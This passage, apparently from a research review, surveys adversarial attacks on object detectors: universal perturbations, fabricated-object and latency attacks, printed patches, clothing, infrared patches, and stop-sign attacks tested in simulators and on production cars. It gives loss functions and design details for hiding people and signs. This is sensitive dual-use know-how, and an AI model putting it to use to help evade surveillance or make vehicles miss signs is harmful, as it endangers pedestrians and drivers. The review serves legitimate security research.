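The image-specific attack removed almost all of YOLOv3's accuracy, while the universal attack left detectors with 17% to 58% of their original scores, and SSD512 still found many objects. But the universal attack is much faster to apply. One perturbation took eight hours to compute and then only 0.00136 seconds to apply, while the image-specific attack on the same detector needed 0.37 seconds per image. At 30 frames per second, only the universal attack could keep up with live video.

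Chow and colleagues describe the universal attack as black-box, but they computed each pattern on the same detector they then attacked with it, so the figures in the table are white-box results. *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack* (2021) reports that simple repeated patterns such as stripes or a checkerboard, made without a model or any optimisation, also disturb object detectors.

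### One perturbation for a whole video

Fixed cameras should make a universal attack easier, because most of the background stays the same from frame to frame. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) computes one perturbation for each clip from such cameras. Part of the motivation is workplace safety, where detectors locate workers and obstacles around machines. The paper attacks Mask R-CNN, which returns a box, a confidence score and a mask of the object's pixels for each detection.

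The attack first runs the detector on the clean frames and merges the masks of all confident detections. Pixels inside the merged mask count as foreground and the rest as background. The loss then has three parts:

L = α L_fg + β L_bg + γ L_conf

L_fg and L_bg measure how far the masks in the perturbed frame depart from the clean ones, averaged separately over foreground and background pixels. Without this separation, the background would dominate the average in a scene with a few small pedestrians. L_conf adds up the confidence scores that are still above the threshold, which the attack is meant to reduce. For a clip of B frames x_b, the full problem is

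minimise −(1/B) Σ L(f(x_b + δ), f(x_b)) + Σ (λ₁‖δᶜ‖_* + (λ₂/2)‖δᶜ‖²_F)

The first sum runs over frames and the second over the three colour channels δᶜ. Because of the minus sign, the attack maximises L, so γ must be negative for the confidence term to lower scores.

The penalty with the subscript F, the Frobenius norm, limits the overall size of the perturbation, and the other, the nuclear norm, shapes its pattern. Any colour channel is a grid of numbers that can be written as a sum of layers, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Plain vertical stripes need only one layer, while random noise needs about as many as the image has rows. The nuclear norm adds up the strengths of all the layers, known as singular values, so penalising it favours a few simple, regular patterns. Jacob and colleagues found that a more common penalty, the sum of all pixel changes, instead produced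 flickering patches that trailed moving objects. Their own perturbations lay mostly in the background.

They used three sets of surveillance video:

- PETS 2009 has seven scenes of people walking and meeting, with about 800 frames each.
- EPFL-RLC shows a university building from three cameras.
- CW4C has 15 clips of a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan.

One baseline was a low-rank form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step and then returns the perturbation to its allowed size. It ran with up to 10%, 50% or 100% of the possible layers. The other baseline used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which also builds structured perturbations under a norm limit. The table gives the number of boxes left after the attack as a share of the original number, and the nuclear norm.

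| Attack | Boxes left, PETS 2009 | Boxes left, CW4C | Nuclear norm, PETS 2009 | Nuclear norm, CW4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | 1.04 | 0.82 | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| PGD, 10% | 0.94 | 0.48 | 39.6 | 36.1 |
| PGD, 50% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 60.9 | 65.2 |
| PGD, 100% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.19 | 41.3 | 37.9 |
| Same, strongest layer only | 0.45 | 0.42 | 17.7 | 14.3 |

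On PETS 2009, the new attack removed 94% of the boxes, while the best baseline removed 37% and had a larger nuclear norm. The Frank-Wolfe attack slightly increased the number of boxes, so its false detections outnumbered any boxes it removed. The new attack also left the smallest share of boxes on EPFL-RLC, where its nuclear norm was 27.5, compared with 31.6 to 43.5 for the baselines. The single-layer version did better than every baseline on PETS 2009 but not on CW4C.

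These perturbations are universal only across the frames of one recording. Jacob and colleagues computed each one from the clip it then attacked, with full access to the detector, and the method assumes the camera doesn't move. Someone attacking a live camera would have to compute the pattern from earlier footage, and it might not work on new people in new places. The comparison also leaves out U-DOS and G-UAP.

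The background may also be a weak point outside surveillance video. *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (2027) reports successful digital and physical tests of a universal attack that hides objects by changing their background.

### Adding objects that are not there

A false pedestrian could be as disruptive as a missing one if it made a car brake. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, computed perturbations that make a detector report an object of a chosen class, even in an empty scene. They start from a "guide" image that contains, say, a dog. The attack selects the internal features most closely tied to the dog and adjusts the perturbation until other images produce similar features in the same region:

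minimise (1/HW) Σ |wᵢ · (vᵢ(x + δ) − vᵢ(g))|²

Here g is the guide image, vᵢ is one channel of the detector's internal features, and H and W are the height and width of the feature grid. The weight wᵢ is large when that channel responds strongly to the guide image and raises the score for "dog".

The universal version used one perturbation per false class, computed from 1,000 images and tested on 200 others. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 16. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the chosen object. BDD100K is a collection of driving scenes.

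| Detector and dataset | Image-specific | Universal, on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| YOLOv5, BDD100K | 98.3% | 97.4% |

The universal attack did about as well as the image-specific one, except for YOLOv5 on COCO. Chow and colleagues had found a large gap between the two kinds of attack when hiding objects. One likely reason for the difference is that a false object can appear in the same place in every image, while an attack that hides objects has to work wherever the objects are. The outlines of the false objects were visible in the perturbations, which fits the view that a universal perturbation works as a feature.

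In the image-specific tests on COCO, halving the pixel limit to 8 cut the attack's success rate from 42.1% to 8.0% on Faster R-CNN, but only from 99.8% to 96.1% on YOLOv5.

### Slowing the detector down

False boxes can also slow a detector down. NMS compares each box it keeps with all the boxes that remain, so the number of comparisons depends on the image. If n boxes don't overlap, NMS deletes none of them and makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

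In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) built a universal perturbation to exploit this weakness. They optimized it to raise the confidence of rejected candidates just enough to pass the threshold, shrink the boxes so that they overlap less, and preserve detections of real objects. They computed the perturbation from 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others.

For clean driving scenes, NMS processed about 80 candidates per image in 2.2 milliseconds. A perturbation tuned to preserve real objects raised this to 9,000 candidates and 13 milliseconds, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. Without that constraint, NMS processed 19,200 candidates in 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the objects. The time grew far less than the number of comparisons, partly because graphics processors make many comparisons in parallel. Shapira and colleagues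 call the worst-case complexity factorial, but Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe it as roughly quadratic, which agrees with the count above.

In a test on video, the stronger version of the attack cut the processing rate from about 40 frames per second to 16, but it also hides most real objects and would be easier to notice. The version that preserved 77% of the objects increased total processing time by 45%.

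The pattern computed for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but it left them detecting only 10% and 5% of the original objects, respectively. A perturbation computed on all three models together slowed all three, so an attacker need not know which of several models is in use. This result does not show that the attack would work on a model outside the set.

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 don't use NMS, and their computing time is almost constant. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed that false boxes can still overload the next stage, the tracker, which matches each frame's detections to objects from earlier frames. They computed a universal perturbation for each of three detectors and tested each one on driving video that wasn't used to compute it. With a maximum pixel change of 8, the attack was fairly harmless on the hardware tested. Detection and tracking together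 took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, ByteTrack, but the system missed no deadlines at 30 frames per second. With a change of 32, which is much easier to see, YOLOv10 and ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines.

### Detectors built on transformers

RT-DETR, one of the three detectors in the TrackFlood experiments, is a transformer. It descends from DETR, which learns to give one prediction per object and therefore needs no NMS. RT-DETR returns at most 300 boxes, and it slowed down the least of the three, by a factor of 1.09. In crowded scenes, however, it overloaded the tracker the most. The perturbations were universal across video frames, but they were designed to add boxes, so the experiments give little evidence about whether one pattern could hide objects from a transformer.

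The evidence that faint noise can seriously degrade a transformer detector's accuracy comes from image-specific attacks. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR, limiting pixel changes to 10 in their PGD tests. The average precision of the smallest version fell from 0.420 to 0.070 on COCO and from 0.378 to 0.034 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The attacks aimed to cause any wrong class prediction, so the lower scores include mislabelled as well as missing objects.

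The PGD perturbations transferred almost fully between the four versions of DETR. On Faster R-CNN, the drop in precision was a little over half as large on COCO and about 80% as large on KITTI. Nazeri and colleagues describe this transfer as limited and suggest combining different kinds of detectors as a defence, but the KITTI figures make that look less promising for driving. Because they computed each perturbation for a single image, it is unclear how much of the effect would remain if one pattern had to work on every image.

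## How do printed patches and camouflage hide people, vehicles and signs?

A printed patch only has to be in the camera's view, so the attacker doesn't need access to the image data. The attack is difficult because the printer, lens, light and viewing angle all alter the pattern before it reaches the detector.

The first patches against detectors existed only in image files. In 2018, Liu and colleagues made one that worked wherever they pasted it and cut YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to 0.02, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch about 40 cm square that hides the person holding it (*Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Much of the later work builds on their method.

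### Training a patch for print

Thys and colleagues start with random colours, keep the weights of the detector YOLOv2 fixed and adjust only the patch. They minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Once that score falls far enough, a different box has the highest score, so the optimisation eventually lowers the scores of all the boxes that could reveal the person.

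At each step, they paste the current patch onto people in photographs from Inria, a collection of full-length pictures of pedestrians. They rotate it by up to 20 degrees and randomly change its size, brightness and contrast, and they add noise. Researchers call this averaging over random changes "expectation over transformation":

minimise E[L_obj(A(p, x, t))]

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph, t is a random transformation and A is the operation that pastes the patch onto the photograph, as in Brown and colleagues' objective for the "toaster" sticker. The resulting patch is universal across people and scenes.

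The other two terms deal with the printer and the camera. Both go back to the adversarial eyeglass frames of 2016. The non-printability score adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in C, the set of colours a printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ min |pᵢⱼ − c|, for c in C

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A plain grey sheet has a total variation of zero, and a fine checkerboard has a very high one. From a distance, several checkerboard squares would merge into one camera pixel, so a pattern that depends on fine detail would stop working.

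Too little or too much smoothing can weaken a patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches that hide cars from above and varied the weight of the total variation term, which smooths the patch. In digital tests, the patches reduced objectness scores by 33% without the term and by 81% at a weight of 1. At a weight of 40, the patch became almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%.

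Simulated transformations leave out much of what happens outdoors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Eykholt and colleagues therefore included photographs of a real sign in their training data. The drawback is that the attacker has to print the clean image and photograph it from many angles and distances to make a single adversarial example.

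### Hiding people

Thys and colleagues pasted patches onto people in new Inria photographs and counted how many of YOLOv2's original detections remained. A patch of random noise left 87% of them. Patches trained to lower only the "person" score left 78%, those trained to lower only objectness left 26%, and those trained to lower the product of the two scores left 39%. The last type came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. This fits the idea that universal patterns act as features. It also limits transfer, because a detector without a teddy bear class has no such feature to respond to.

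These are white-box results from edited image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it generally worked when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. They reported that the patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

The 2019 patch did much worse in a later comparison. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tested it and newer patches on eight other image collections, seven of them from driving. They also used a stricter measure of success, counting an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person has no box touching them. The usual scoring rule requires an overlap of at least 50%. If a detector draws a box around only the upper 40% of a pedestrian, that rule counts both a missed person and a false box, and mAP falls, even though a car would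 still brake.

The table gives the share of images in which this happened. All the optimised patches were computed on YOLOv2. T-SEA is a 2023 patch attack, and P3A is Cao and colleagues' own. The last column gives mAP on Faster R-CNN, where lower values normally mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | YOLOv2 (white-box) | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | mAP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4% | 18.2% | 23.1% | 82.5 |
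| Thys and colleagues | 21.9% | 19.5% | 31.6% | 74.7 |
| T-SEA | 67.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 53.4 |
| P3A | 71.3% | 31.2% | 47.5% | 27.0 |

Even on the detector it was made for, the 2019 patch was only slightly better than a random one, so a random patch is an important baseline. The comparison also shows that mAP can be misleading, because on Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowered mAP much more than the 2019 patch did but hid people in fewer images. The new measure has a weakness too, since an image of a crowd counts as a success if a single person disappears.

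P3A differs from earlier patches in two main ways. Its loss multiplies the confidence scores by the overlap with the largest person in the image, so it targets boxes that are confident and well placed. Its training also pads half of the images to 1,920 pixels square. Inria photographs average about 630 pixels across, so padding shrinks a person's height and width, relative to the image, to roughly a third of what they were, similar to a pedestrian in a driving scene.

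In a physical test, Cao and colleagues taped a patch printed on A4 paper to the chest of a person who stood still, facing an approaching car. A phone in the car filmed the last 20 metres at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, missed the person for 69 consecutive frames (2.3 seconds), mostly within the last four metres. With three older patches, the longest continuous misses lasted 0.17 to 0.40 seconds. With a blank sheet of paper, the detector reliably detected the person.

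The low speed makes this result more relevant to parking and other slow manoeuvres than to faster driving. A car at 50 km/h covers four metres in 0.3 seconds, so it would have to start braking well before reaching the distance at which this patch worked continuously. The detector also ran on recorded video, whereas a commercial car has its own software and often other sensors.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present TriPatch, a patch that at once lowers the detector's confidence, moves boxes away from the person and interferes with NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes. The loss term aimed at NMS penalises overlap between confident boxes. Less overlap would by itself help more boxes survive NMS, so any hiding effect of this term probably comes from the confidence scores it also contains.

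On Inria images, TriPatch reduced white-box mAP more than the 2019 patch did on each of eight detectors. The mAP fell to 0.9 on YOLOv2, compared with 5.7 for the older patch, and to 28.4 on Faster R-CNN, compared with 39.4. Yan and colleagues also tested every pairing of training detector and victim detector, and mAP stayed below 45 in all of them. Their table and text are inconsistent about which axis shows the victim, so it is hard to tell which training detectors produce the patches that transfer best.

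In the physical trials, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to the side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and report high success rates, especially from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but many security cameras are much farther from the people they record. At 10 metres, the same patch would span less than a sixth as many pixels in each direction as at 1.5 metres.

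### Clothing and camouflage

A stiff board held in front of the chest is awkward and works only from one side. Clothing avoids both problems, but it wrinkles. To design an adversarial T-shirt, Xu and colleagues simulated how fabric bends using thin-plate splines, which stretch an image smoothly between marked points. Hu and colleagues used a repeating texture so that any visible part of the cloth carries the pattern, and later designed clothes on 3D models of the body.

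Huang and colleagues' "universal physical camouflage" spreads several patches over the body, including the arms and legs. It is universal because the same patterns are meant to work on different people. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, it was much weaker than a single chest patch. The eight detectors still reached an mAP of 49 to 64, including 62 for Faster R-CNN, the detector Huang and colleagues had made the camouflage for.

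Clothing patterns also did little in Cao and colleagues' tests. The T-shirt pattern and the repeating texture each hid a person from YOLOv2 in 24% of images, compared with 16% for a random patch. But the researchers pasted the patterns on as flat patches, so the test does not show how well a whole garment would work.

### Hiding vehicles

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and pasted it onto objects in everyday photographs from COCO. The patch reduced mAP to 23.6 and 29.3 on those two detectors, and to 32.1 on SSD, which was not used in training. On SSD, mAP was 56.9 with a grey patch and 37.5 with the 2019 patch. The new patch is universal across images and objects, and to some extent across models.

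Zhu and colleagues attribute part of this to a new way of weighting the two training detectors, but removing it raised mAP by less than half a point on every detector. Removing the old smoothness term had a larger effect on Faster R-CNN, raising mAP from 29.3 to 37.8. They also placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator and on real vehicles, and they show pictures of the results but give no success rates.

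Du and colleagues hid real cars from a detector for aerial images. They trained separate patches for two places, a side street seen from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres. Each patch was universal across cars and photographs at one location. One design covered part of the roof with a 1.2 by 0.8 metre sheet. The other surrounded the car with three 3.2-metre strips on the ground, so the driver could park between them. In one example, the strips lowered a car's objectness score from 0.91 to 0.29.

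Woo and Lee compared the same two designs. In edited photographs of the street, the strips reduced objectness scores by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. Random patterns in the same positions reduced them by 21% and 29%. When printed and tested in the street, the roof patch did better, reducing scores by 66 to 80%, while the strips reduced them by 57% on one car and 25% on another. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues for the physical figures, and the sites and patch sizes match, so the printed patches may not be the ones that Woo and Lee tested digitally.

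Measured by mAP, patches trained with simulated rain, fog and snow were stronger in all six of Woo and Lee's digital comparisons. Their conclusion that this training does not help is true of the objectness scores but not of mAP.

### Stickers on traffic signs

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a plain black or white sticker that would cause errors on different traffic signs when placed at the same spot. They edited Street View pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and tried every position that fitted on all three. The search needed only the model's outputs, so the attack is black-box.

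The best black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size. It made the model label all three signs as a pedestrian crossing, with 65 to 88% confidence. The best white sticker failed on the yield sign. Almost every successful sticker produced the label "pedestrian crossing", much as faint universal perturbations push most images towards one dominant label.

The evidence that the sticker is universal is limited, because Etim and Szefer chose its position on the same three pictures they used to report success. They did not test it on a fourth sign or even on another photograph of the same stop sign. The model they attacked was a small classifier that names the sign in a picture. A detector would first have to find the sign in the street, and the sticker was not designed to prevent that. They did not print the sticker, and because it covers about a fifth of a sign, it would be easy to notice.

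An attacker can also put the sticker on the camera instead of on the sign. In 2021, Zolfi and colleagues made a translucent patch for the lens. It is universal across images because it stays on the lens for every scene, and in physical tests the detector missed 42% of stop signs. But the attacker needs to reach the camera, which is harder than reaching a sign.

### Attacking with scores alone

The patches for people and cars were all computed with full access to at least one detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a method that uses only the confidence scores a detector returns. It makes a separate patch for each image, so it is not a universal attack. PatchBandit chooses a promising position, tries small random changes to the patch there and repeatedly adjusts the pixel values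 in the directions that lower the main object's score. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

An attack counted as successful if the score of the detector's original top class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower. Attacks succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer. The typical patch covered 8% of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and 1% on Faster R-CNN.

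MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. The figures for Faster R-CNN differ by the same factor of about 22, so the smaller numbers may count rounds of updates, each needing several queries. The researchers compare their method with a universal patch from 2023 that took about 110,000 queries. If 1,079 is right, the universal patch would need fewer queries in total after about a hundred images, although the two attacks targeted different detectors.

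In a small physical test, an image-specific patch worked less well on bottles other than the one it was made for. The printed patch caused YOLOv5 to label the original bottle as a chair or a television. On the two other bottles, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle, though with a misplaced box and, in one case, a confidence of 0.81.

### Infrared patches

Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour, so ordinary ink has little effect on them. The image depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, which is how efficiently it radiates heat. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it looks cold to a thermal camera even when it is as warm as the body underneath.

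Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an upper-body patch from foil and insulating tape in *AdvDyn*, a project led from China's National University of Defense Technology. Its pattern is a coarse 8-by-6 grid of cells, each either cold or at normal temperature. They optimized the pattern to make the detector's internal features for the person resemble those for the background. The same pattern can be used for different people and poses.

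In digital tests on thermal driving images, the patch hid 81% of people from YOLOv5, while the best of three earlier infrared attacks hid 24%. The patch's success rate was 60% against Faster R-CNN, 50% against the transformer DETR and 24% against YOLOv8.

The physical patch hid people 94% of the time indoors and 82% in fields, but only 53% in cities. Chen and colleagues then computed separate patterns for cities and fields. The city pattern worked 80% of the time in cities, while the field pattern worked 91% of the time in fields but only 31% in cities. Specializing the patterns made each more effective in its own setting but less universal across backgrounds.

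A panel of 24 cells, whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, lets one patch switch between patterns. With the matching pattern, it hid people 82% of the time in fields and 56% of the time in cities, less often than the foil did.

### From the image file to the street

Few studies measure digital and physical success in comparable ways. The table lists those that come closest. It gives the success rate for the "toaster" sticker and the infrared patch, and the reduction in objectness score for the car patches. The sticker figures come from MohajerAnsari and colleagues' summary of earlier attacks.

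| Attack | In image files | In front of a camera |
|---|---|---|
| "Toaster" sticker, on classifiers | 98–99% | 93% at 1 m |
| Patch on a car roof | 73% | 66–80% from 40 m, 25–79% from 60 m |
| Strips around a car | 86% | 25–57% from 40 m |
| Infrared patch on a person | 81% | 94% indoors, 82% in fields, 53% in cities |

An attack sometimes works better in physical tests than in digital ones. The infrared patch did better indoors than in the image files, probably because the indoor tests used one person close to the camera while the files showed street scenes. A good result in a corridor is therefore weak evidence that the patch would work on a city street.

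Patches lose some of their effect outside digital tests partly because printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and cameras process colours differently. Woo and Lee cite work by Wei and colleagues in which differences between cameras strongly affected how well patches worked. The infrared patch avoids most of this problem because it needs only two materials, but it still depends on contrast. In digital tests with plain patches, a grey close to the background's hid 35% of people, while the darkest patch hid 82%.

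A patch appears smaller and less detailed in the image as the camera gets farther away. The infrared patch has large cells, and its success rate fell only from 98% at 2 metres to 90% at 8 metres. The P3A patch, which had much finer detail on a sheet of A4, hid the person continuously only at close range.

A flat patch also looks narrower when it turns to the side, appearing only 71% as wide at 45 degrees to the camera as from the front. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch in training, but only by tilting it like a picture hanging crookedly on a wall, which does not prepare it for this narrowing. Chen and colleagues simulated changes in perspective, and their patch still worked 92% of the time at 45 degrees.

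Movement changes the light and angle from frame to frame, and can blur the pattern. In the street tests from above, the roof patch cut one car's score by 75% when it was parked and 66% when it was moving. A second car's score fell by 80% when it was parked in the shade, and by about 71% both when it was parked in the sun and when it was moving through sun and shade. Strips on the ground work only if the car is in the right place between them. Woo and Lee think this is why movement weakened the strips so much more than the roof patch, which moves with the car.

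### What this means for surveillance

Thys and colleagues had in mind an intruder who holds up a patch to get past a camera that raises an alarm when it detects a person. The intruder has to stay hidden in nearly every frame. The 2019 patch left 26% of detections in place in its best digital test. If misses in successive frames were independent, it would hide someone for a full second of 30-frame-per-second video about once in 10,000 attempts. In practice, neighbouring frames are similar and misses come in runs, but the longest run for this patch in Cao and colleagues' road test was 12 frames. An alarm that waits for several detections in a row would be easier to avoid.

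But an intruder has some advantages. The target is a single place with a known camera, and Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker with footage from that place could use it to train a patch. The patch would be less universal but probably more effective. The intruder could also rehearse the right distance and angle.

Someone who wants to walk through a city without being tracked has a harder task, because they pass many cameras at different heights and distances and do not know which detectors process the video. They need a patch that works on detectors it was not optimized against. The best one in Cao and colleagues' comparison hid people from such a detector, YOLOv4, in only 31% of images, compared with 18% for a random pattern. The recording's owner can also run a newer detector on it later, and a person who watches it will probably notice the strange pattern. A patch that hides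 someone from a person detector may not defeat a separate face recognition system.

Protecting privacy and evading security rely on the same technique, so better patches for privacy would also help intruders. Current evidence suggests that patches work better for intruders, who can prepare for one camera. But researchers staged all of these trials, mostly with a cooperative subject and a detector they had chosen, so the results do not show how often people use such patches against working surveillance systems, or how often the patches work.

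## Do attacks on detectors change what a vehicle does?

A patch can make a detector miss a stop sign in most frames of a video, and the car may still stop. The detector's output passes through several more stages before it affects the brakes, and a short run of correct detections at the right distance can be enough to stop the car. In simulations and on production cars, most of the published attacks that hide traffic signs have failed to change what the vehicle does. Attackers do better if they account for the whole vehicle when designing the pattern, or if they make a false sign appear instead of hiding a real one.

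Most of these patterns are universal across viewpoints of one sign, but not across objects.

### Between a missed box and a crash

The detector usually passes its boxes to a tracker, which can follow an object even when a box is missing. A typical tracker starts a track after a few consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses (four and six, respectively, in Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system). A planner then uses the tracks to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

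For a stop sign, the deadline is the braking distance. At speed v and deceleration a, it is

d = v² / 2a

A car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. Braking more gently at 3.4 m/s², it needs about 18, 26 and 36 metres. To make the car cross the stop line, an attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than its braking distance. Hiding the sign only at shorter range achieves little. The P3A patch, for example, has a range of about four metres, less than half the hard-braking distance from 25 mph.

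Attacks on steering are also hard to sustain because, when a car begins to swerve, its camera views the road from a new angle and the controller normally steers back. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) searched for coloured rectangles that, when painted on the road, would make a simulated car leave its path. They optimised each pattern over three slightly different drives along the same stretch so that it would still work after the car had begun to correct itself.

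Other sensors can also prevent a crash. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) points out that a car that misses a stop sign may still detect crossing traffic and brake for it. But a second source of information can be fooled too. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

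### Stop signs in simulation

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks on stop signs would make a simulated car break the law. The researchers printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018; Zhao and colleagues, 2019; Jia and colleagues, 2022). They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often the detector found it at each distance.

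They then used these rates in a driving simulator. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The simulated car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over all distances. Yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 shows why. It hid the sign in 53.1% of frames on average, but in only 9.6% at 15 to 20 metres, just before the braking distance for 30 mph. If misses were independent, the chance of six in a row at that range would be 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

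The 71.2% figure also overstates the effect of the attack. It comes from YOLOv2, which detected no stop signs beyond 20 metres even without an attack. Its miss rate for unaltered signs, averaged over distance in the same way, was 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The absence of violations depended partly on the simulated car's settings. In further tests at 35 mph with gentle braking, Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, it caused none. A car that brakes gently must start braking about 36 metres from the sign instead of 20, and at that distance the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

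### Designing the attack around the vehicle

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks sample the sign's size during optimisation. The earlier attacks used every size within a broad range equally often. But at constant speed, a car sees a small, distant sign for much longer than a large, close one. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The number of frames in which it has a given size is therefore proportional to

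1 / s²

As a car approaches a sign, the sign spends 25 times as many frames growing from 20 to 21 pixels as from 100 to 101. The new attacks used this distribution of sizes, but left out those the sign would have only within the car's braking distance or beyond the detector's range.

The table shows the share of simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line under the redesigned attacks. The original attacks caused no violations in these cases. Wang and colleagues left out combinations in which the car also ran an unaltered sign.

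| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The 10% result also needed an extra smoothing term. The attacks' success rate at hiding the sign in individual frames rose much less, from 41.0% to 62.3% for the attack on YOLOv5. The location of the extra misses mattered more. Between the braking distance and the limit of the detector's range, that attack's success rate more than doubled, from 26.6% to 57.4%.

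Hiding pedestrians proved easier. Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs in its original design and in 82% after a redesign. Wang and colleagues report no control runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may be due to the detectors' own weaknesses.

These are all white-box results, and the simulated car relied on its camera to find the sign or person. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They expect this to make attacks harder but not impossible, since other researchers have designed objects that both sensors miss.

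### Tests on production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the computer security conference NDSS 2025, tested how well the same three attacks transfer to production cars. The team computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination by driving past the printed sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

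The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The original figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car. Eykholt and colleagues' attack, with a reported rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

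An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the right time. The test did not measure whether a car would have driven through a junction. Still, a function that recognised every ordinary stop sign failed completely against two attacks made without access to its model. Wang and colleagues informed all the manufacturers and did not name the vulnerable car.

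### Memory for signs

Three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this "spatial memorisation". They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds.

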